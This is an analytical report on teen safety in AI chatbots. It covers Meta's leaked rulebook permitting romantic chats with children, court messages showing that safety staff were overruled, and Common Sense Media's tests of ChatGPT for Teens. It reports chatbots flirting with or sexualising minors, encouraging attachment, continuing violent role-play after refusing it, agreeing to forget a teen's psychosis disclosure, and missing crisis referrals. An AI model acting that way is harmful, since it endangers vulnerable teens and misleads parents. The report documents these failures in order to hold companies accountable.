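Strict limits could take comfort away from the teens who have the least of it. Kim and colleagues accept that adolescents with poor relationships may benefit from a supportive chatbot, particularly when they have little other support. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. This evidence is only correlational, but so is most of the evidence that chatbots make people lonely, so critics who accept the latter can't fairly dismiss the Japanese study for that reason.

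A chatbot can comfort someone without claiming to care about them. In a month-long trial, relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but it produced no lasting gain in emotional or social health. If teens respond similarly, a lonely girl using a relationship-avoiding chatbot would miss out on a small improvement in mood. That would still matter to her, and she would lose more if a cold reply discouraged her from talking about her problems at all.

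Limits on role-play have a clearer drawback, because they could stop children from practising social skills. Of the children who use AI, 40% told Common Sense Media that they had practised conversations or social skills with it, as did 47% of those who find it hard to make friends. A shy 13-year-old who rehearses asking to join a lunch table needs the chatbot to play a classmate. Google's February wording on role-playing content, read literally, would prevent this, even though the chatbot is preparing the teen to talk to people instead of replacing them.

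Stricter rules in one chatbot may push teens to apps with weaker safeguards. A boy who finds ChatGPT too distant can download a companion app in a minute, and the audit of goodbye messages suggests what he might encounter there. More than half of Kim and colleagues' participants had already used such an app. None of the surveys described here measured whether stricter rules cause teens to switch, so the size of this effect is a guess.

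Most minors use chatbots mainly for fun and schoolwork, so they probably won't switch to another one because ChatGPT declines to call itself their friend. The teens most likely to leave are those who want a companion, and the limits are meant to protect those same teens. Keeping a general-purpose chatbot deliberately cosy to retain them would be a poor solution because it would expose every other teen to the same style.

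It would be better to limit warmth as little as possible. A lonely teen loses little of practical use when a chatbot stops claiming to have feelings, complaining about being left and promising lifelong loyalty. The transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment was more clinical than the published rules require. A third conversation, sympathetic but without any of those behaviors, would have come closer to testing what OpenAI and Google have promised.

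## What leaked and court documents show about internal rules

A published rule protects teens only if the people who train the chatbot follow the same rule. Parents normally can't check this, because companies keep their internal standards private. Some of Meta's became public when Reuters obtained the company's chatbot rulebook in August 2025. Five months later, New Mexico filed Meta employees' emails and messages in court as part of a child-safety lawsuit.

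### The rulebook

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long and covers the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

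Meta's internal standards allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. They also allowed chatbots to praise a child's looks, including those of an eight-year-old in one example. Chatbots could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta doesn't allow children under 13 on Facebook or Instagram, so the second rule, read literally, left out the teenagers who were allowed to use them. Meta says its policies prohibited sexualising children.

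The internal rule on romance would have allowed a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old that it loved her back, a reply that Google's and OpenAI's published rules for minors forbid.

The rulebook also allowed some cruel content. It banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. Its example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which a teen could paste into a class group chat. Another rule let the chatbot write false stories as long as it labelled them untrue. The example was a false claim about the health of a living British royal, but a user could also request a false story about a classmate and delete the label before sharing it.

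The standards allowed violent images as long as they didn't show death or gore. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not one girl impaling another. It could also show someone punching or kicking an elderly person.

None of the reported passages on demeaning statements or violence sets stricter limits for minors, though some of these allowances are defensible for adults. A novelist may need a racist character, and a picture of a playground fight could illustrate a leaflet against bullying. Meta had no comment on the race and violence examples. Spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised the other passages the agency had asked about, so they were presumably still in use when the report appeared.

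Other parts of the document were quite protective. Chatbots could not encourage users to break the law or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice. Its writers could evidently draw fine distinctions when they wanted to protect somebody. They separated three similar requests for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift. The chatbot had to reject two outright, and could answer the third with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

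### How a permissive line becomes a reply

The standards define what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train its chatbots. Contractors who grade hundreds of replies can't ask the legal department about each one, so they use the standards to decide doubtful cases.

In a hypothetical example, contractors review 1,000 chatbot replies to lonely teenagers, and 50 of the replies are flirtatious. Under a strict standard, the contractors reject all 50, and training makes such replies rarer. Under a permissive standard, they approve all 50, so training does not discourage them. If the company also rewards replies that keep people talking, and flirtatious replies do, the next version may flirt more often, even without instructions to do so.

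According to Meta's document, the outputs it calls "acceptable" are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Gizmodo, a technology news site, likewise explains the term as meaning allowable. Meta's contractors therefore had no instruction to make chatbots romantic with children. But this distinction matters less than it might seem, because a minimum standard has the most influence when nothing else encourages better replies. Unless another rule or preference discouraged romance with minors, a reply that barely met the standard was no more likely to be corrected than a good one.

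A rulebook can also distort a company's safety tests. If it permits romantic replies to children and testers use it to decide what counts as a failure, those replies pass and the reported failure rate is too low. It isn't known whether this happened at Meta. US Senator Markey (2025) asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a September 2025 letter whether the company used the document in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. He also asked how examples got into the document and who had to approve them. The answers to these questions would show where the process failed.

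According to Markey's letter, Meta told him in October 2023 that it was "imperative" to build models on data from teens as well as adults. If some of that data came from romantic conversations that the standards allowed, Meta could have trained later models on behaviour it had permitted in earlier ones. Companies filter such data, though, and there is no evidence of what Meta filtered out.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. The Content Risk Standards governed what Meta's own chatbots could write to a child, rather than which users' posts could stay up on a social network, so Meta can't blame another user for what the chatbots write.

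Internal grading guides are unusually informative because contractors need specific instructions for judging awkward replies, while a company can write its help pages around what it wants parents to expect. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called such guides some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies were more open about these decisions.

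### What Meta had heard before the leak

Markey first wrote to Meta about chatbots in September 2023, urging it to keep minors away from them. He also asked whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users. He says Meta ignored that question. His warning was early but general, so it doesn't show that Meta knew its chatbots would become romantic with minors.

The Wall Street Journal's April 2025 investigation combined months of testing with interviews of people familiar with Meta's internal operations. Its testers found that Meta AI and user-made chatbots would engage in sexual conversations, and sometimes escalate them, even when the user was underage, according to Fortune (2025). Some chatbots did so in the voices of celebrities, even though Meta had assured the celebrities that it would not use their voices that way, the Journal's sources said, according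 to TechSpot.

People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Zuckerberg had pushed to loosen the chatbots' guardrails to make them as engaging as possible. One change exempted romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young users.

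In March 2025, Meta's head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, told a conference audience that safety guardrails had been an "overcorrection" and that Meta wanted to move towards more freedom of expression. Irwin's reported remarks were about AI in general and did not address minors. But when a company loosens its rules for everyone, teens get the looser rules too unless it sets stricter ones for them.

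Meta called the Journal's testing "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and said it had taken further measures against people who spend hours manipulating its products. The complaint has some merit, because testers who probe a chatbot for months can show what it is capable of, but not how it usually behaves.

It is a weak defence for a product open to teenagers, however, because teenagers also push chatbots to see what will happen. The judge in the New Mexico case noted that Meta had explained at length how adolescents get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they didn't use its chatbots as instructed. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court described malicious or mischievous use as "reasonably expected".

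Within three days of the Journal's report, accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio, the part of Instagram where users create and find chatbot characters. 404 Media discovered this by testing several accounts, and Meta did not immediately respond to its request for comment. On 29 April, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg that they were appalled by the findings and that Meta had put profit ahead of children's safety. Even after the report and the letter, the passages permitting romance with children stayed in Meta's rulebook for another three months.

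### The messages New Mexico obtained

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 and later used the case to demand records about its chatbots. The resulting messages date mostly from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its chatbot companions. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries Reuters' account of them. Its headline is overstated, because the attorney general made the claim, not a court, and the messages give a more mixed picture of what Zuckerberg wanted.

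The documents concern two dangers: adults using chatbots that play minors, and teens talking to romantic chatbots. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that creating romantic under-18 characters for adults was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such a product "sexualizes minors". Both were right, but their messages address only the first danger.

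Other messages address that second danger. In February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted passed on Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, and that adults should not use under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to emphasise choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

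In the same March exchange, one employee wrote that they had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI team had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

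Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. He said even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. Stone's statement describes the February message fairly, but it doesn't address non-explicit romance or the rejected parental controls.

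Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The evidence about his views comes from colleagues' accounts, and on parental controls it is third-hand, because an employee was repeating what other managers said he had decided. Such accounts can be unreliable, since managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. The messages are much better evidence that safety staff objected and were overruled, because the people involved were describing their own experience.

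The charge of cherry-picking also has to be weighed against the fact that Meta holds the rest of the records. New Mexico complained in court that Meta had refused to hand over all its internal chatbot documents, while Meta argued that they were irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta also declined to consent to a subpoena for a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, who claimed that its lawyers had interfered with internal research on youth safety. Companies resist broad demands for documents for ordinary reasons, including cost and employees' privacy. But Meta could have released any context it thought was missing. Because it resisted, the public record is incomplete in ways that may or may not favour the company.

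### Was it a mistake?

Stone told Reuters that the passages about children "were and are erroneous" and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that Meta had removed them. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative instead described the passages as hypotheticals, not actual policy. That explanation doesn't help Meta much, because the conversations in a grading guide's examples are always hypothetical, and contractors are still supposed to judge real replies by them.

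The claim of error deserves more consideration. A lawyer or ethicist who approves a document of more than 200 pages may not have read every example, or may have read an earlier draft, so approval of the whole document is weak evidence that every reviewer agreed to let chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Large companies also commonly have policies that contradict each other because different teams wrote them.

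However, the passages look deliberate. They include a general statement, examples of permitted wording and a boundary between what a chatbot could and could not write about a young child. Markey found it telling that the document repeatedly used examples involving children, who are not supposed to be on Meta's platforms. Including those examples is to Meta's credit, if anything, because children do get in and a rulebook that left them out would be worse, but Meta still needs to explain the rules it set for those cases.

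The messages from 2024 suggest an explanation. Colleagues said Zuckerberg believed explicit conversations with at least younger teens should be off limits, but they did not mention a ban on romance. Employees were working on romantic chatbots for minors at the time. A careful employee asked to turn that position into grading instructions would produce roughly this kind of rulebook, which permits romantic conversation with a child but forbids describing sexual actions during role-play. The Journal's sources described the same distinction as an exemption for romantic role-play.

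This is an inference. No published document shows who wrote the passages or what instructions the writers had, and the rulebook's reference to an eight-year-old goes beyond anything in the reported messages. Still, the inference fits the evidence better than the explanation that the passages were a drafting error. If it is right, Meta's mistake was a product decision that the rulebook recorded accurately.

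The timing also counts against Meta. If it had discovered an error in its rules after the Journal's investigation, it would have corrected it in May. It removed the passages in August, after Reuters asked about them. Perhaps nobody thought to compare the investigation's findings with the grading instructions, but that would be a serious failure, because the instructions are an obvious place to look when a chatbot misbehaves.

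The record indicates that while Meta said publicly that its policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, its trainers were working from instructions that allowed romance with a child. A parent could not have learned this from the public rules. Markey concluded that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety", but the record doesn't support a claim that broad. Several senior employees argued for stricter limits, and by their colleagues' account Zuckerberg accepted some.

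Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that Stone also acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. But if the training instructions permitted what the policy prohibited, some of the inconsistency came from the rules themselves, and better enforcement would not have removed it.

### What Meta changed afterwards

After the Reuters report, Meta said it was changing its policies but declined to provide the updated rulebook, so nobody outside the company could compare the new wording with the old. Most of the later changes that parents can see restrict access or add supervision tools.

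| Date | Change | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Minors lose access to AI Studio | The Journal's investigation |
| August 2025 | Meta removes the passages on romance with children | Questions from Reuters |
| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters | Two months after the Reuters report |
| January 2026 | Meta pauses all teen access to AI characters | The New Mexico trial is about to start |
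| July 2026 | Meta announces alerts for parents when a teen's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide | Between the trial and the judgment |
| October 2026 | Parents can see a teen's topics in the Meta AI app | Two months after the judgment |

Teens still had access to AI characters after Meta closed AI Studio in April 2025, since Meta paused that access in January 2026. Meta described the pause as a step towards the parental controls it had promised in October, and said it would last until an updated version of the characters was ready. Almost two years before the pause, employees had written that their request for such controls had failed. Meta said that in the meantime parents could see whether their teen had been chatting with AIs on Instagram, but this did not let them stop further chats.

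Meta made many of these changes under pressure from journalists or a court. The timing doesn't prove that the pressure caused them, since features take a large company months to build and Meta may have started earlier. The New Mexico judge observed that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the litigation. Parents can take some comfort from that, but it also suggests that teens using a chatbot nobody is investigating may wait longer for similar protections.

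The supervision tools introduced in 2026 would probably not reveal that a chatbot had become romantic. The alerts reported in ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) cover only one kind of emergency. The topic lists that Meta added to the Meta AI app in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*) still do not show the conversations themselves.

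In late 2026, whether chatbot romance with a minor is against the law or only against Meta's policy depends partly on where the teen lives. The New Mexico judgment orders Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot interactions with users under 18 in that state. Meta's settlement with other states' attorneys general the same month contains no such ban, as Torrez complained in Gioino (2026), *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists protections that include time limits and a block at night on Facebook and Instagram, but no rule on what a chatbot may say. Families in those states mostly have to trust Meta's current instructions to its trainers, which Meta hasn't published.

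### Companies whose rulebooks have not leaked

There is some evidence that Meta is worse than its competitors. The Journal found that Meta was unique among major technology companies in offering such a broad range of social interactions with its AI personas, including romantic role-play, according to TechSpot. A company that offers romantic role-play has to write rules about how far it may go, including when the user is 14, so it has more decisions to get wrong than a company that forbids romance altogether.

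But that finding concerns what the products offered in early 2025, not how carefully each company trained its chatbot. The leaked rulebook doesn't cover OpenAI, Google, Snap or SpaceXSI. Outsiders see a company's internal standards only if an employee leaks them or a lawsuit forces their release, and neither has much to do with how good the standards are. A company that writes detailed rules even runs a greater risk of embarrassment than one that relies on contractors' judgment, although the second company's chatbot may well behave worse.

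Settling a lawsuit can spare a grieving family a trial, but it also removes the occasion on which a company's internal messages would most likely be read out in public. Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters, agreed in principle to settle suits from families in four US states, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. One suit came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the company's chatbots. The parties did not disclose the terms.

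OpenAI has published far more of its instructions than Meta, and parents benefit because anyone can compare its Model Spec with what ChatGPT writes. There could still be a gap of the kind found at Meta, because contractors may work from more detailed guidance than the Spec provides. The Meta case shows that such detail matters, since a rule like "No sexualised role-play with minors" leaves unclear whether a declaration of love counts.

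### How often it happened

The leaked standards don't show how many minors had a romantic conversation with a Meta chatbot. In another invented example, a million teens use the chatbots in a month. If one in 10,000 has such a conversation, that is 100 teens, and if one in 100 does, it is 10,000. The rulebook and the messages are consistent with either number. Clegg was worried that sexual interactions could become the main use among teenagers, but that was a forecast and doesn't show how common they were.

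A chatbot won't necessarily do what a permissive rule allows. The model may decline to flirt with a child because of something it learned elsewhere in training, or a classifier may block the reply. The Journal's tests suggest that chatbots can also do what the rules forbid. Its testers got them to go well beyond what the leaked standards allowed. Those conversations broke Meta's internal and public rules, so stricter wording alone would not have prevented them.

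Internal test results come closer to measuring how chatbots behave. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for New Mexico, cited tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta responded that it never released the product tested. The testers also wrote their prompts to provoke failures, so the failure rate does not measure how often ordinary teens encounter them.

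In finding that users interact with Meta's chatbots in a sexualised and harmful way, the judge cited testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, rather than the employees' emails from 2024. The emails are better evidence of what Meta's staff knew and which safeguards they had asked for.

Documents like these are more useful to parents and lawmakers for disproving a promise than for confirming one. The Content Risk Standards were enough to show that Meta's public account of its rules was unreliable, even without evidence from a conversation with a real child. If Reuters had obtained a strict rulebook instead, it would have shown only that Meta gave its contractors sensible instructions. Someone would still have had to open a teen account and see what the chatbot wrote.

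## What testers found using teen accounts

In the summer of 2026, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts. They sent about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August and the rest afterwards. On 7 October the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teens off it until it was safe for them.

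On launch day, Common Sense Media, the testers' organisation, described a distinct experience for minors as the right direction in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, but it says the product doesn't match the announcement. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, on three promises that a trusting parent would hear: the chatbot will tell you if your child is in trouble, it won't act like a friend, and it won't just do the homework. Torney says ChatGPT behaves much as it did before on all three.

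### The same prompts, before and after

The first round of testing ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Testers registered accounts with ages from 13 to 17, linked some of them to a parent's account and mostly kept the default settings. After the new mode launched, they checked that their accounts had it and sent the same prompts again. Two rounds are better than one because they can show whether the failure rate is rising or falling.

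The institute acknowledges that the main weakness of its comparison is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so nobody can tell whether a difference came from the teen mode or from the model. That matters to OpenAI's engineers, but less to a parent, who mostly needs to know what replies a teen gets now.

All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try image generation, group chats or voice. Leaving out voice may matter, because it is on by default for teens and a chatbot that talks aloud could easily seem more like a friend. The institute also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed, which is a bigger problem for judging whether a reply sounds like a friend than for checking whether it names a hotline.

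### Romance refused, friendship barely changed

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds. OpenAI kept this promise more clearly than its others, though ChatGPT was already refusing such requests before the launch.

The chatbot was less firm when testers talked to it as if it were their partner. It turned down an open romantic advance, but when a tester asked it a jealous question, as someone might ask a boyfriend, it answered as the boyfriend. The safeguard seems to detect romantic wording better than romantic situations.

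ChatGPT also took part in violent role-play, although OpenAI's rules for teens forbid it in the first person even when it isn't graphic. In one scene involving a gun, ChatGPT declined to play along and then continued the scene in its next sentence. In another, it promised to keep the violence non-graphic and narrated a father getting his daughter to safety. Few parents would mind the second reply, but the first is more worrying because a parent who glanced at the conversation would see a refusal and might stop reading. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes Lauren Jonas of OpenAI as saying that the model "should not role-play with a teen". It lists the block on role-play among the safeguards that worked, which is too generous given the scenes with guns.

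Testers sent 168 prompts from a 13-year-old's account and again from a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch, to find out whether ChatGPT still behaved like a friend. Most of the new replies were functionally identical to the old ones, and several were nearly word for word the same. In both rounds, when a tester wrote that other friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also told a tester that it liked how their chats jumped from one subject to another.

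Many of the prompts invited a personal answer, so the Model Spec's wording about *initiating* relational framing may not cover all of these replies. But a chatbot that tells a teen it likes their chats breaks the stricter rule in the launch announcement.

When testers described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother or a stranger online, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult, but it rarely did so when the possible problem was the teen's attachment to ChatGPT itself. So the model can follow OpenAI's commitment to real-world support, but tends not to when the teen is relying on ChatGPT. This difference is more telling than findings that depend on how a rule is worded.

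Timing may explain part of this, since the models can lag behind the Model Spec by up to three months and the second round started only a week after the launch. A test in December might give better results. But the promise parents read in August included no warning that the models might take time to meet it.

The testers came closest to testing for bullying when one of them dismissed a ChatGPT reply as "gay". On one account ChatGPT joked back in similar slang, while on another it explained that using the word as a put-down can be disrespectful. A tester who had tried the remark only once would have reported a good chatbot or a bad one, depending on which response they happened to get.

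### Keeping a teen's secrets

According to the institute, under the updated rules for under-18s, ChatGPT should not help a minor hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver. This is much more specific than the "extra care" OpenAI announced in December 2025.

ChatGPT often followed this rule. In a long exchange about an eating disorder, it refused to help a 13-year-old hide her habits from her mother and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The institute's clinical reviewers thought that much of what it wrote in crisis conversations was sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

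ChatGPT did worse when a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget everything and tell nobody. It replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. The institute counts this as a breach, which is fair because a later conversation would start without the most important thing this user had told it. But a teen who really was joking has good reason to want the record gone, and OpenAI lets everyone delete memories. A sensible compromise would be for the chatbot to keep a disclosure like this until it had at least checked how the teen was doing.

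In another exchange, on a 16-year-old's account with parental alerts on, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact the parents. A teen would take that to mean nobody would find out, but OpenAI's reviewers could still alert a parent.

### What a teen in crisis was told

Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these from 13-year-olds' accounts in both rounds. The institute published the percentages in the table. The 95% intervals are calculated from those percentages, assuming the two rounds are independent samples.

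| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 | −19 to −1 |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% | −10 | −19 to −1 |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 | −11 to +5 |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | +1 to +13 |
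| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 | −17 to −3 |

The hotline figure fell from 33% (about 66 of 201 replies) to 23% (about 46 of 201). The standard error of this 10-point fall is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 201 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 201), or about 4.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the real fall could be trivial or almost twice the reported one.

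The two rounds weren't independent, though, because testers used the same 201 prompts in both. A paired calculation would count only the prompts whose result changed. If 20 prompts lost their hotline and none gained one, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points. If instead all 66 prompts with a hotline lost it and 46 others gained one, the interval would run from just below zero to about 20 points, and the fall could be due to chance. The institute hasn't published the counts needed to tell these cases apart.

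The change in hotline mentions between the two rounds varied widely by topic. Mentions fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Replies about eating disorders named a hotline in neither round. The average fell by 10 points, but it combines large changes in opposite directions and could have risen if more of the prompts had been about drugs and fewer about depression.

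These topic results suggest that ChatGPT's instructions or training changed for whole subjects at once. If so, the 201 prompts provide less evidence than 201 independent prompts would, and the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

The institute's headline, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is correct, since 26% of the replies after the launch contained none of the three resources. But ChatGPT did about as poorly in July, before the launch, when the figure was 23%. The difference is well within chance.

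A hotline also isn't the right answer to every prompt. A depressed 13-year-old who isn't in immediate danger may be better off talking to her mother than phoning a stranger, and ChatGPT recommended a trusted adult more often after the launch. But some teens have no adult they can trust, and they can still use a hotline. A reply can suggest both. For suicide and self-harm, where a missing number could matter most, 12% of replies in both rounds offered no hotline, professional or medical resource.

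ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists had decided that none of the 30 warranted one. Teens who are given crisis resources for problems like losing track of homework may stop reading them.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the institute's findings and says its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. Both claims could be true, because OpenAI's figure may be a count that grew as more teens used the mode or raised these subjects, whereas the institute measured a rate on fixed prompts. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its own rate.

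### Follow-up questions

Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, such as whether the teen felt faint right then. Afterwards, only 13% did. The institute considers this a serious loss because clinicians ask such questions to find out how urgent the danger is.

A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that kept teens talking when the chatbots should have sent them to a person. The two complaints are consistent, because asking whether someone has taken anything is different from asking whether they would like some coping tips. Still, a company trying to remove the second kind of question might remove the first as well. Whatever OpenAI intended, the outcome was bad on both counts, since ChatGPT stopped checking on the teen but kept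 offering to continue the conversation.

The replies also became about half as long and harder to read. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the average reading level of replies to matched prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, the level of a 15- or 16-year-old.

### No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts

In a separate test of parental alerts, the institute opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then played four invented teenagers in crises over suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived even though the danger was explicit from the first few exchanges.

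Four alerts arrived during the longer rounds of crisis testing. Before the launch, one account received two alerts, the first three hours after the first crisis-level message and the second three days after it. After the launch, another account received one alert for self-harm and one for disordered eating, each within an hour of testers raising the subject. None of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no more as the testers continued.

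The institute concludes that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. But OpenAI told the institute that a parent's and a teen's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The company believes "the bulk of" the testing may have finished before the accounts had been linked that long, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

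The testers then found in their records that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told NPR that several accounts had passed the waiting period and still produced nothing.

The meaning of the result depends on how many of the 12 accounts had passed any linking delay. If all of them had, and each counts as an independent trial, zero alerts would still be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 22%, because a system that alerts 22% of the time has a 5% chance of missing 12 in a row (0.78 to the power of 12). That would be a damning result for a safety feature. But if a delay had blocked the alerts on nine accounts, only the other three would be evidence of how well the system detects a crisis, and zero alerts in three trials would be compatible with a rate of up to about 63%.

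If OpenAI's system caught nine crises in ten, it would miss three in a row only once in a thousand tries. So even if only three of Siegel's "several" accounts were valid, they are enough to reject the idea that alerts are dependable, unless something else blocked the alerts on all of them. They are not enough to show that alerts almost never work.

The evidence for the institute's own theory is weaker. Its example of a self-harm alert comes from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. Unless testers had been using that account before the launch, it had a few days of history, not weeks. It was also a paid account, like those in the first round, while all the accounts in the alert test were free. History, time since linking and type of account could each explain why some accounts produced alerts and others didn't. A better test would link new accounts, wait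 a day, and then vary one of these factors at a time.

None of this helps a parent who linked the accounts one evening in September because they were worried. OpenAI added a mention of the three-hour wait to its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft. It announced alerts for eating disorders on 18 August but didn't start them until 10 September. The institute found that OpenAI had not told parents when the new features went live.

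### A 13-year-old on an adult's account

Testers also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote like young teens. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, puberty, summer camp and needing a lift from a parent. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen mode.

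OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test can't show that the system would have failed on day 14. Acting on one sentence could also be a mistake, because a parent or teacher might write as a 13-year-old to see what happens.

But OpenAI also confirmed in its reply that a teen who enters a false birth date may use ChatGPT for up to two weeks without the full teen protections. It told Fried that users get some added content protections during that time, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI promised in January to default to the safer experience when it lacks information, and this delay makes that promise less reassuring than it sounded.

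A parent who sees a reply acknowledging that the user is 13 could wrongly assume the protections are on. The main model can pick up an age from the conversation, but a separate system decides which mode the account gets, and in this test the mode never matched that age.

### Homework, breaks and bedtime

With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 homework tests, although it first showed a reminder about Study mode in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of the assignments. With Study mode on, a new button labelled "Show me the answer" often appeared. During Study Hours set by a parent, a teen could leave Study mode by deleting a short tag from the message. Brian X. Chen, a columnist who tried the product, similarly concluded in The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026) that ChatGPT for Teens includes a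 study tool but still does a user's homework.

OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it intentionally lets teens exit Study mode, and said it chose a flexible design after consulting teens and education experts. That choice is defensible for a 17-year-old, and becomes a problem only if the parent who set the hours believes the teen can't leave Study mode during them.

Break reminders are more directly relevant to emotional dependence, but they almost never appeared. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the testers saw two reminders, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders apparently depend on the length of a single chat, so a lonely teen who opens a new chat for each worry could talk all evening without seeing one.

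Quiet Hours, which lets parents block ChatGPT at set times, worked better than the other controls. But it relies on the clock of the teen's device, so a teen can get around the block by changing the time zone. A parent who also controls the device's settings can prevent this.

### Who pays the testers

ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. The institute's industry-related funders, as listed by Common Sense Media, are the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest. The institute says it alone controls its standards and findings. OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment and could point out factual errors, but had no say over the ratings.

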